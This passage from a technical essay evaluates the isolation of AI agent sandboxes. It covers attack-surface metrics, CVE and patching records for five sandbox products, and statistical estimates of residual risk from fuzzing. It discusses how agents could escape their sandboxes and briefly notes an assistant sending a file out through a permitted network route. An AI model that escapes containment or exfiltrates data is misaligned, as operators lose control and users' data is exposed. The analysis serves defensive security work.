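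They also analysed 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006, which yielded 202 observations. Flaws in methods with higher privilege tended to have higher severity ratings, and flaws that required more access rights tended to have lower ones. Both results were statistically significant. However, Microsoft rates flaws by their impact and how hard they are to exploit, and privilege and access rights are stand-ins for those two things. The results therefore confirm only that the inputs agree with Microsoft's judgement. Whether methods with a high ratio are more likely to contain flaws can't be determined from this data, because every bulletin describes a flaw, which leaves no methods without flaws for comparison.

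Manadhata and colleagues acknowledged that they had validated the steps of the method but not any particular result, such as the ranking of the two servers. They planned to compare measurements with real attacks. Manadhata and Wing's later evidence came instead from security patches for open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD. The attack surface measurement should fall when developers repair a known flaw, and with most of the patches it did. This does not show that a program with a lower measurement suffers fewer attacks.

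### Flaws near the surface

If attackers enter at the surface, flaws near it should matter most. In *Beyond the Attack Surface*, Munaiah and Meneely tested whether known flaws cluster near the surface. They studied 16 releases of FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and seven of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. For each program they drew a call graph, a map of which functions call which. They marked the functions that developers had changed after release to fix a vulnerability, 280 in FFmpeg and 1,705 in Wireshark.

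They gave each function two kinds of score. Proximity is the average number of steps along the graph from the function to the entry points it can reach. Similar scores measure the distance to exit points and to functions that make dangerous system calls. The other kind, the risky walk, comes from a simulated attacker who starts at a function, usually an entry or exit point, and moves at random along the calls and returns. At every step there is some chance the attacker gives up and starts again. The score is the share of time the attacker spends at the function. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages in the same way.

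Functions with known flaws lay significantly closer to the attack surface in 15 of the 16 FFmpeg releases and in all seven Wireshark releases. The difference was mostly medium-sized in FFmpeg and large in Wireshark. These functions also had higher risky-walk scores in 13 of the FFmpeg releases and all of the Wireshark releases.

The scores were much less useful for picking out individual functions. Munaiah and Meneely compared a model that used the scores with a simpler one based on each function's length and number of connections.

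| Program | Model | Share of flagged functions that had a flaw | Share of flawed functions that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | length and connections | 1.14% | 72% |
| FFmpeg | with surface scores | 1.56% | 55% |
| Wireshark | length and connections | 2.45% | 53% |
| Wireshark | with surface scores | 3.33% | 60% |

Using the surface scores, a reviewer would find one function with a known flaw in every 64 flagged in FFmpeg and every 30 flagged in Wireshark. This is better than choosing at random, since on average developers had repaired only 0.67% of FFmpeg's functions. But as the FFmpeg model gained precision, it missed more of the flawed functions.

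The cluster of flaws near the surface has two possible causes. Code that handles outside data may contain more flaws, or people may find more flaws there because their tests also start at the entry points. In the second case, the deeper code contains flaws that nobody has found. Munaiah and Meneely used records of repaired flaws, so their data cannot distinguish between these causes.

### From system calls to kernel code

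For a container, the most important part of the attack surface is the host kernel, and the simplest way to measure it is to count the system calls that the filter permits. IBM's Nabla containers kept this count very low by giving each application its own small set of operating-system functions, so that it rarely needed the host. *A new approach to container isolation with Nabla*, a FOSDEM talk abstract, reports that popular programs such as Redis and Node.js could run this way with fewer than nine system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov have since counted calls for current agent sandboxes.

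Counting system calls gives each call equal weight, but some lead to much more code than others. A call that returns a process's identification number runs very little code, while one that passes commands to devices can lead into many different drivers. Kurmus and others (2013) accounted for this difference by measuring the kernel code that a particular workload can reach.

James Bottomley, who promoted containers at IBM, used reachable code to estimate risk. In *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, he objected that people called virtual machines safer than containers because they "feel" safer, and that nobody had compared the two quantitatively. His measure covers horizontal attacks, in which one customer of a cloud service attacks another through code that both share. It multiplies the amount of shared kernel code that a workload reaches by an assumed density of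 flaws:

horizontal attack profile = code reached × flaws per unit of code

Bottomley also defined a vertical profile, which covers all the code that a service runs from input to output, including the application. *Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018), a report on Bottomley's conference talk, described the horizontal measure as imperfect but a starting point.

One of the report's readers objected that the tests showed only the kernel functions that specific workloads had used. An attacker can make any call the filter permits, including ones that no benchmark makes. mato (2018), who had co-written a paper on Nabla's design, replied that its filter permits only eight calls. That limits the problem for Nabla, but not for sandboxes that permit more calls. For those, a trace of normal use gives only a minimum for the reachable code, and the true amount may be far larger. The gap is likely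 to be wide for AI agents, whose choice of tools is hard to predict.

### Is the density of flaws constant?

If every part of the kernel has the same density of flaws, a sandbox that reaches half as much kernel code has half the risk. The assumption is attractive because the density cancels out of any comparison, so nobody has to know it.

The available evidence suggests that flaws are not spread evenly through code. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) used crash records from Windows 8 to estimate which program files lay on the attack surface. These files made up 48.4% of the total and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, so a file on the estimated surface had, on average, about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as a file outside it. Ozment and Schechter found that the code added in OpenBSD 2.4 had almost four times as many reported flaws per line as the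 oldest code.

Both studies counted known flaws, so some of the difference may reflect where people searched. Neither measured the Linux kernel, where the variation could be larger or smaller. Still, a fourfold difference in flaw density would overturn many rankings. Suppose sandbox A reaches 1,000 kernel functions and sandbox B reaches a different set of 500. If both sets have the same flaw density, A has twice as many expected flaws as B. If B's functions have four times the density, B has twice as many as A. Ranking the sandboxes by amount of code is safe only if they differ in size by a larger factor than they could differ in density.

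### When one surface contains the other

The strongest case for the metric does not need a density, a weight or a probability. Suppose an operator takes a sandbox and removes one entry point, such as a system call or a virtual device, and changes nothing else. Every flaw that an attacker could reach only through that entry point is now out of reach, and no new flaw has become reachable. The set of reachable flaws in the reduced configuration is contained in the original set:

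flaws(reduced) ⊆ flaws(original)

The same attacker therefore cannot have a better chance against the reduced configuration, no matter how unevenly the flaws are distributed, and even if nobody has found any of them.

The Sasser worm, for example, exploited a memory flaw behind a Windows interface that anyone could call in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 to reduce the attack surface, and the worm did not affect that version, as Manadhata and colleagues recount.

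Removing an entry point does not help if the attacker can reach the same flaw another way. Howard and colleagues describe a flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. An attacker could reach the flaw through a web page or an email, because the browser and the email program both used that component.

The argument also supports only a ranking, not a measure of how much stronger one boundary is than another. Removing ten system calls might eliminate most of the reachable flaws in a sandbox or none of them, and an operator cannot tell which from the count. An operator can still use the ranking to choose between two filters for the same container when one permits a subset of the other's calls, or between two builds of a virtual machine monitor when the only difference is that one lacks a device.

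Moving an agent from a container to a microVM removes its direct access to the host's system calls, but adds a monitor, virtual devices and the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines. Because each attack surface has parts that the other lacks, attack surface alone does not settle the choice between them. Comparing them also requires some estimate of how likely each part is to have a flaw.

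## Five agent sandboxes compared on six measurements

Andronchik and Lokhmakov applied several popular measures, including attack surface and CVE counts, to the same products. If all the measures measured strength, they should roughly agree on which products are strong. The study is a 2026 preprint, and its test code is on GitHub as orbitalab.

All five products run code for AI agents, and each has a different engine. E2B uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor and microsandbox uses libkrun, all of which create microVMs. Daytona runs containers with runc. gVisor, the userspace kernel, is both a product and an engine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed the products on one Linux server, kept the default settings and made six measurements:

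- Attack surface: how much kernel functionality the sandbox leaves within reach.
- Information leakage: how many of 28 probes inside the sandbox returned facts about the host, such as its total memory.
- Added protections: which of seven standard Linux restrictions an operator can add without changing the product's source code.
- CVE history: how many flaws in the engine received an entry over 24 months, and of what kind.
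- Patching: how soon the engine's developers fix a flaw, and how soon the product adopts the fix.
- Fuzzing: whether the engine's developers publicly test it with generated inputs.

The threat model assumes a single operator on trusted machines, with no outside network access, so the results do not apply to a cloud provider whose customers share machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also did not attempt any escapes, and therefore could not check which of the six measurements best predicts escape resistance.

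They reject a combined score and warn that any overall ranking made now could reverse once someone tests features such as each product's network controls and handling of secrets.

### The engines side by side

The CVE figures cover the period from 20 May 2024 to 20 May 2026.

| Engine (product) | System calls permitted | CVEs | Escape-class CVEs | Public fuzzing by the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
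| Firecracker (E2B) | 55 | 2 | 2 | none |
| gVisor (gVisor) | 84 | 3 | 0 | continuous, with public results |
| Cloud Hypervisor (Arrakis) | no comparable figure | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, compiled but not run |
| libkrun (microsandbox) | no comparable figure | 0 | 0 | none |
| runc (Daytona) | no comparable figure | 4 | 4 | two narrow test programs, run by an outside service |

The system calls are those the engine's own process may make to the host kernel, not those the agent's program may make. libkrun doesn't filter them. Cloud Hypervisor does, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't report how many calls its filter permits. They missed the filter at first because they had checked only Cloud Hypervisor's main thread, and the filter covers only the other 32 threads. Docker's standard filter permits 361 calls unconditionally, but Daytona's default settings turn that filter off.

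A CVE is escape-class if the flaw could let code in the sandbox change or control something on the host, rather than only leak information or stop a service. The label includes potential escapes, for which nobody has published a complete exploit.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also measured attack surface by testing whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features connected with past flaws. Code could reach five of them in gVisor, seven in E2B, eleven each in Daytona and microsandbox, and twelve in Arrakis. gVisor has a smaller attack surface than Firecracker on this test, but a larger one by the number of permitted calls. The tie between Daytona and microsandbox is misleading, because code in a microVM mostly reaches its own guest kernel, while code in a container reaches the host's kernel.

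Information leaks fit the usual ranking of the three types better. E2B and microsandbox had none, Arrakis had one, gVisor two and Daytona ten. An operator can prevent Arrakis's leak by changing a setting, and gVisor's two come from files that it does not yet imitate. Most of Daytona's result directly from sharing the host kernel. Because the causes differ, Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not treat one leak versus two as a difference in isolation.

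The CVE counts are too small to rank the engines. If all five had the same underlying rate, 11 CVEs would be split at least this unevenly about 46% of the time. That calculation treats the flaws as independent, but three of runc's four were closely related and appeared on the same day, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker. The types of flaw are more informative. Thirteen of the 16 CVEs in runc's whole history are escapes, whereas gVisor's only recorded escape dates from 2018.

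Andronchik and Lokhmakov mark Cloud Hypervisor as best and list Firecracker below gVisor, although Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker have two CVEs each and gVisor has three. Their stated rule, that fewer CVEs are better, would tie Firecracker with Cloud Hypervisor. Counting only escape-class CVEs would put gVisor first. Their reasons for placing Cloud Hypervisor first include its mature design, which is a judgement, and its small attack surface, which they had already measured separately.

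The order also depends on which date is used for each flaw. Cloud Hypervisor's developers disclosed their escape-class flaw on 14 May 2026, six days before the period ended. OSV's *CVE-2026-45782* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates the CVE record to 9 June. Counting by the record date puts the flaw outside the period and leaves Cloud Hypervisor with only one CVE and no escapes.

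### Kernel flaws and the layers that inherit them

In the same 24 months, the Linux kernel received about 3,500 CVEs, roughly 320 times as many as the five engines together. Part of the gap exists because the kernel developers assign CVE numbers generously. The kernel's total was also still rising as late entries arrived. But all five products run on a Linux host, so an operator cannot ignore the kernel's flaws.

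Containers inherit the most of these flaws and gVisor the fewest, according to Andronchik and Lokhmakov. In a microVM, a flaw in the guest kernel may give an attacker control of that kernel, but the virtual machine monitor still separates the attacker from the host. For example, E2B announced on its *Insights* page in April 2026 that a kernel flaw known as Copy Fail did not affect its sandboxes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite the same flaw as one that affects containers directly but microVMs only through the guest kernel.

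A discovery from summer 2026 contradicts their claim that a flaw in the host kernel leads to an escape from a microVM only if the monitor also has a flaw. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw in KVM that could let an attacker inside a virtual machine run code on the host. KVM is part of the host kernel, so guests depend on it whichever monitor the operator chooses. The flaw was about 16 years old when developers patched it in June.

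Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that Januscape threatens hosts that accept untrusted guests and offer them a particular virtualization feature, so not every microVM was exposed. Januscape lets attackers escape the kind of machine that Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun create, but the totals for all three exclude it because it counts as a kernel CVE.

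### Firecracker's filter and its two escapes

Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five engines, but both of its CVEs are escape-class. The bulletins from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which develops Firecracker, describe flaws in Firecracker's own software. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), published in January, concerns a companion program that provides a second barrier around the microVM, and AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), published in April, concerns the monitor. These bulletins conflict with Andronchik and Lokhmakov's explanation that the flaws were in kernel code that the filter still permits.

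A tight filter limits which calls an attacker can make to the host kernel after taking over the monitor. But the number of permitted calls doesn't indicate how many flaws the monitor or its companion programs contain.

The count of two escapes also makes Firecracker look worse than the bulletins suggest. AWS reports that the April flaw affects only installations with an optional feature turned on. Running code on the host would also require further conditions, such as an unusual guest kernel. Neither flaw affected AWS's own services. An operator with default settings was exposed to at most one of the two flaws, but the table counts both.

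Andronchik and Lokhmakov also use the CVE record to judge whether each product suits particular needs. A product qualifies for escape resistance without caveats if its engine had no escape-class CVEs in the period and has either continuous fuzzing or a tight filter. Only gVisor meets this standard. The three microVM products qualify with caveats, and Daytona does not qualify.

Under this rule, Firecracker would have qualified without caveats on 1 January 2026. It had the tightest filter, and its only earlier CVEs dated from before 2021. AWS lists the release current on that date, version 1.14.0, as affected by both flaws it disclosed later. Firecracker's rating would have fallen between January and May because people had found flaws, even though the fixes had made the software slightly safer.

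### What zero CVEs can mean

Before 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed in their method that Firecracker had no published escape. Its first escape-class flaw was published on 23 January 2026, and a second followed on 7 April. Cloud Hypervisor's first came on 14 May, so two of the three microVM engines lost their clean records in less than four months.

The study's own history of Firecracker includes a potential escape from before 2021, so "no published escape" was accurate only if it excluded potential ones. Two of the three flaws disclosed in 2026 are also potential escapes. If potential escapes are excluded, the January flaw was Firecracker's first escape and Cloud Hypervisor still had none.

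The flaws had also existed before anyone published them. OSV lists Cloud Hypervisor's flaw as present from version 21.0 until the developers fixed it in version 51.2. Throughout those releases, the engine's escape count was zero even though it had an escape-class flaw. The clean records ended when outsiders examined the code. An outside researcher reported Firecracker's January flaw, Anthropic reported the April one, and a member of the Qubes OS security team found Cloud Hypervisor's in a manual audit.

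libkrun, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov left unranked, still has a count of zero. They consider three explanations. libkrun might have no flaws, nobody might have searched for them, or its developers might have fixed some without requesting a CVE. They think the first improbable for any substantial program and the second most likely, given the lack of public fuzzing and academic study.

libkrun and Firecracker are similar in size, at about 72,000 and 85,000 lines of code, so size does not explain libkrun's zero. Public attention differs much more. About 2,100 people have starred libkrun on GitHub, compared with 34,200 for Firecracker. Stars are a poor measure of how much experts have searched the code, but they suggest that fewer people know libkrun's.

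The zero for libkrun could also be due to chance. Suppose its underlying rate were two CVEs in 24 months, like that of the other two microVM engines. If CVEs arrive independently, the probability of none in that period is e⁻², or about 14%. So even if people had searched all three engines equally hard, libkrun's record would be weak evidence that it has fewer flaws.

Public fuzzing would make a zero easier to interpret, because it would show that somebody had been searching. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing of Firecracker, though they had expected the project to run it continuously and the fuzzing to account for about 60% of the engine's CVEs. AWS may well fuzz Firecracker internally, but outsiders cannot check how much it does or what it finds.

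Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs in its public code. One of them already covered the component with the escape-class flaw, but the project's automatic checks only compiled it without running it. The manual audit found the flaw instead. An operator who counted fuzzing programs would have credited the project with a search it was not carrying out.

gVisor's CVE count depends on which date is used. Its developers release a fix first, and the CVE follows months later. They released their first fixes for all three CVEs in the table between October 2023 and March 2024, before the study period began. If CVEs were counted by the date of the first fix, gVisor would also have zero. That count could still rise, because flaws fixed during the period may yet receive CVEs.

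This practice also hides the results of fuzzing. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the discovery of five CVEs, three in gVisor and two in Cloud Hypervisor, and could not attribute any of them to a fuzzer. For gVisor, that does not mean that fuzzing failed, because a flaw that the fuzzer finds and developers fix before anyone requests a CVE never enters the record.

### Fixes that products adopt late

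A fix to an engine protects an operator only after the product adopts it. Many products pin their engine, which means they keep installing one exact version until somebody changes the setting. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the time products took to adopt fixes varied far more than the time engines took to produce them. The table shows the situation around 21 May 2026.

| Product | Engine's delay from disclosure to fix | State of fixes in the product |
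|---|---|---|
| gVisor | none; fixes preceded recent CVEs by 165 to 458 days | current |
| Daytona | 0 days for 15 of 16 CVEs, 26 days for one | current |
| microsandbox | no CVEs to measure | engine updated every one to three months |
| E2B, self-hosted | 0 days | one fix missing for at least 44 days |
| E2B, cloud | 0 days | not public |
| Arrakis | 0 days | two fixes missing, for at least 90 and 7 days |

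The developers of the engines runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor usually prepare a fix in private and publish it on the same day as the flaw. The delay is then zero whether the repair took a day or six months. Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat the zero as a sign of an orderly process rather than of speed.

The headline figure for Arrakis is 471 days, the time since it had last changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor, whose developers had published 12 releases in the meantime. Comparing this with the engine's own figure of zero days exaggerates the difference, because 471 days is the age of a version and zero is the wait for a fix. Arrakis was not missing a security fix until the engine's developers published one, and its longest delay from that point was 90 days. That is still much longer than any engine's delay. One of the two fixes Arrakis lacked was for the escape-class flaw.

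The study reports that the Firecracker pin in self-hosted E2B was 399 days old, which cannot be right. It dates the pin to April 2025, but Firecracker's *Releases* gives 20 January 2026 as the release date of the pinned version, 1.14.1. The pin was therefore at most 121 days old.

The correction also affects the list of missing fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine whether E2B's build contained the fix for Firecracker's January flaw. AWS lists 1.14.1 as a version that contains the fix, so a build of that version very probably has it. The fix for the April flaw was missing, but its absence exposed E2B's users only if their installations had the optional feature turned on.

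Daytona's patching rating went from one of the worst to the best during the study, although nothing about the product had changed. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first assumed that its users would install runc from the package archive of Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Ubuntu's maintainers had decided not to fix three of the runc flaws in that package and had left another open for more than 625 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov then checked Daytona's instructions and found that users get runc from Docker, whose version included every fix. Operators who don't follow the instructions can still end up with the unpatched package.

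The type of isolation did not predict which products had the fixes. Arrakis runs code in a microVM but had an engine with a known escape-class flaw. Daytona runs code in containers, usually considered the weakest of the three types, but had every available fix for its engine. Daytona is not necessarily stronger overall, though, because its design prevents an operator from adding five of the seven Linux restrictions in the study, while Arrakis prevents none. An operator would have to weigh Arrakis's missing patch, which an update can supply, against Daytona's design, which only a change to the product's code can alter.

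A score for the engine can also understate a product's security. In June 2026, after the study, runc received another CVE for a flaw with limited effects on the host. This raised the engine's CVE count, but according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), attackers cannot exploit the flaw under Docker, which Daytona uses by default.

The opposite happened with Kata Containers, which was outside the study. It runs containers inside virtual machines and can use Cloud Hypervisor as its monitor. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* lists 2026 escapes caused by how Kata sets up a supporting program on the host. A count of Cloud Hypervisor's CVEs would not include these flaws, even though an attacker could use one to leave a virtual machine that Cloud Hypervisor was running.

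An outsider may be unable to measure the delay for a hosted service. Under the procedure for releasing Firecracker builds in E2B's *fc-versions*, staff give a new version to some users, then to everyone, and only then change the public default. The published version can therefore be older than the one E2B's cloud customers are using, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov rated the cloud service's patching as opaque.

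## Fuzzing and the probability of a flaw not yet found

The comparison of five agent sandboxes recorded only whether each engine's developers fuzz it in public. The log of a fuzzing run can also be used to calculate an upper limit on how often inputs of the kind tested make the program fail, even if the run found no failures. For an isolation layer, one input might be a sequence of system calls, and a run might test millions of them.

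Residual risk is the chance that a flaw remains after testing has stopped finding any. Fuzzing researchers define it more narrowly, as the chance that the next generated input triggers an undiscovered bug. The two can differ enormously, because even if a program is certain to contain a flaw, the next input may be very unlikely to trigger it.

### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose every trial has the same chance p of failing and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

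(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%, but a higher rate would make 300 clean trials in a row unlikely. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. One failure in the first 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

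The calculation uses only the number of trials, whether each trial is a generated input or an attempt by an AI agent. It therefore gives the same limit for a fuzzer that explored a program thoroughly as for one that kept repeating similar inputs, after the same number of trials.

### Behaviours seen exactly once

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology for telling those two fuzzers apart. If an ecologist surveys insects in a forest and many species turn up only once, the next insect may well belong to a new species, but if every species has turned up dozens of times, the survey is probably close to complete. Böhme treats each generated input as a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species.

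The method needs only two counts: n, the number of inputs, and f₁, the number of behaviours that appeared exactly once, known as singletons. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, then gives

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁/n

To see why this works, suppose behaviour i has a chance pᵢ of appearing on any one input. It appears exactly once in n inputs with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding up all behaviours gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves

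Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is also the probability that behaviour i does not appear in the first n − 1 inputs and then appears on the nth. So the expected value of f₁/n equals the probability that the nth input shows a new behaviour. After millions of inputs, the probability for the next input is practically the same, so f₁/n can be used to estimate it without knowing the individual pᵢ.

If a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 inputs (n) and seen five behaviours exactly once (f₁), the estimated chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, or 0.0005%. The tester should expect to run about 200,000 more inputs before seeing one. If no input has caused a failure, any failure would be a new behaviour. Böhme therefore uses f₁/n as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a failure.

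The zero-failure limit is usually the tighter bound on failures alone. A million inputs without a failure give a limit of 3/n = 0.0003%, which is below the Good-Turing figure whenever f₁ is greater than 3. The Good-Turing estimate also indicates how much the fuzzer has left to explore. With 5,000 singletons instead of five, the zero-failure limit would be the same, but one input in 200 would still reveal something new.

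Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-decoding library. The last row of this table applies the zero-failure limit to Böhme's counts.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance of a new path (f₁/n) | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
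| Expected wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | about 15 min |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Zero-failure limit on crashes (3/n) | 0.05 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first check and 31 seconds at the second. A tester who relied on that time would have concluded that discovery was speeding up, although it had slowed about tenfold.

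Böhme also estimated the total number of paths the fuzzer could reach. The formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 24 hours, it gave a total of about 5,200 paths, with roughly 110 still to find. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, about 300 more than after the first day. The estimate was therefore too low, which is consistent with Böhme's description of the formula as a lower bound.

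Böhme limits these guarantees to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its ways of altering them, and to errors that the monitoring tool can recognise. The tool in the libjpeg-turbo test recognised memory errors. Such a tool would not detect an agent sending a file out through a permitted network destination, as happened with Anthropic's desktop assistant, because no memory error occurs.

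### Fuzzers that change their own odds

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each behaviour's chance of appearing stays fixed. This is true of a blackbox fuzzer, which generates inputs without using the results of earlier ones. AFL, a greybox fuzzer, records which code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches new code as a seed, and makes later inputs by altering the seeds. Reaching one part of a program makes it more likely to reach neighbouring parts, so the chances change as it runs. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimate adaptive bias.

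In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run, for example, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes, and a forecast from the same family of methods predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after another five. It reached 83.3%, a jump that Böhme attributes to AFL's feedback. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point. In a wider evaluation covering six programs and 8.2 months of computing time, Böhme judged the error reasonably low despite the feedback.

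*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in a greybox campaign. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reached that level.

They proposed two kinds of correction. The reset estimator counts only singletons found since the fuzzer last added a seed, or a chosen number of seeds, because the odds change only when a seed is added. The mean local estimator keeps a separate record for every seed. It estimates the chance that altering each seed will reveal something new, then averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed.

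### Newer tests of the estimators

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, examined both the original estimator and the corrections, and found a different error that makes the Good-Turing estimate too high in blackbox fuzzing. Testers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and one input can run through hundreds of new blocks.

Lee and Böhme invent an example program with a rarely visited branch about a thousand blocks long. After 99 inputs there are four singletons, and the estimated probability is 0.04. Input 100 enters the long branch, which raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so their estimate is 3/100 = 0.03.

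They tested this version on eight real programs, using AFL++ (a successor to AFL) with its feedback turned off. They ran 20 campaigns of 24 hours each on every program. To find the true chance of reaching new code at any moment, they ran as many more inputs as the campaign had already used and counted how many reached new code. They then worked out when a tester would stop if told to do so once that chance fell below a threshold. The times below are averages in minutes.

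| Program | Threshold | Correct time to stop | Good-Turing | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| FreeType | 1 in 1,000 | 9.8 | 26.8 | 10.7 |
| libpng | 1 in 10,000 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

For SQLite, the old estimator would have wasted almost six hours. For libpcap, a library that captures network traffic, both estimators failed badly. The fuzzer found very little new code there, which left few discoveries to base an estimate on.

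Reaching new code is only a proxy for finding a new bug. Lee and Böhme also fuzzed four programs with bugs that a blackbox fuzzer can find within a day, and compared the estimates with the actual chance of hitting a bug not yet found. Across the four programs, the average error ranged from 124 to 3,557 times the true value for Good-Turing, and from 39 to 348 times for the new estimator. Both erred on the cautious side, but a tester could not use either to measure the risk.

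With greybox feedback turned on, the corrections from 2021 erred in opposite directions. The reset estimator was too low for all eight programs, by a factor of about 2,600 on average and nearly 200,000 at worst. The mean local estimator was about 70 times too high, and about 33 times too high after Lee and Böhme adapted it to count inputs instead of blocks. Part of the excess comes from new seeds, meaning those the fuzzer has not yet altered, because the method gives each one at least a 50% chance of producing something new. If the fuzzer picks equally among ten seeds, one new seed raises the overall estimate to at least 5%, even if the other nine are well explored.

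Overestimating the residual risk wastes computing time, while underestimating it can lead a tester to stop too early and declare a program safe. A published estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher says which estimator and kind of fuzzer produced it.

Estimates of the total reachable code are also hard to check, because researchers rarely know the true total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that nobody can work out from a real program's code how much of it inputs can reach. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found these estimates too low.

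In February 2026, Attanayake and colleagues published the design of two experiments, ahead of the results, to test a proposed remedy. The remedy is to wait until the number of behaviours seen once equals the number seen twice. The hypothesis is that by then feedback adds little more and the estimate becomes reliable. One experiment will compare greybox and blackbox estimates on real programs. The other will use artificial programs in which every part is reachable by construction, so the true total is known.

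### The price of the next discovery

A fuzzing campaign that finds no flaws is more reassuring if continuing it would also be expensive for an attacker. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how discoveries grow with computing power, using two greybox fuzzers, almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They estimated the results of larger campaigns by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so their cost estimates are too low.

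Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. Within a fixed time, the number of additional vulnerabilities found in 25 programs with one known vulnerability each rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Each additional vulnerability therefore multiplied the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor. Linear fits explained 98.6% of the variation for one-minute campaigns and 97.3% for eight-minute ones.

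A logarithmic pattern like this can arise when some flaws are many orders of magnitude rarer than others. If one input in a million triggers the first flaw, one in ten million the second and one in a hundred million the third, each flaw takes about ten times as many inputs to find as the one before.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical defender whose 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs. The defender rents 100 times as many (2.5 million) for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

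The result is encouraging for defenders only if the attacker uses the same fuzzer. Firefox had been fuzzed for years before the AI search of 2026 led to 271 fixes in one release. Böhme and Falk's curve describes the effort needed to keep finding flaws with one method, so it could not have predicted what a different method would find.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants faced the problem of testing that finds nothing long before modern fuzzing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to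 produce a single failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether the trend in failures could shorten the test. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended that trend to the required reliability and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the six programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if one generously assumes that the trend continues perfectly.

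*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about a wider set of evidence: testing, reliability growth models, models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. Each has a limit on how low a failure rate it can support. Combining them lets an assessor justify a lower rate, but not one low enough for the most demanding systems.

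Fuzzing weakens the part of this argument about time, because a fuzzer can run inputs much faster than a system receives them in use. Butler and Finelli allowed for this, and calculated that a system that receives one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 days if testers can run ten inputs a second.

Under the zero-failure limit, showing that a system has at most a 1% chance of failing during a year takes about 300 times as many failure-free test inputs as the system will receive in that year. An isolation layer that handles 1,000 inputs a second would need about 9.5 trillion. In 2018, according to Böhme, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software was already running about 10 trillion a day across more than 50 projects, so the number of inputs is no longer the main obstacle to a claim this modest.

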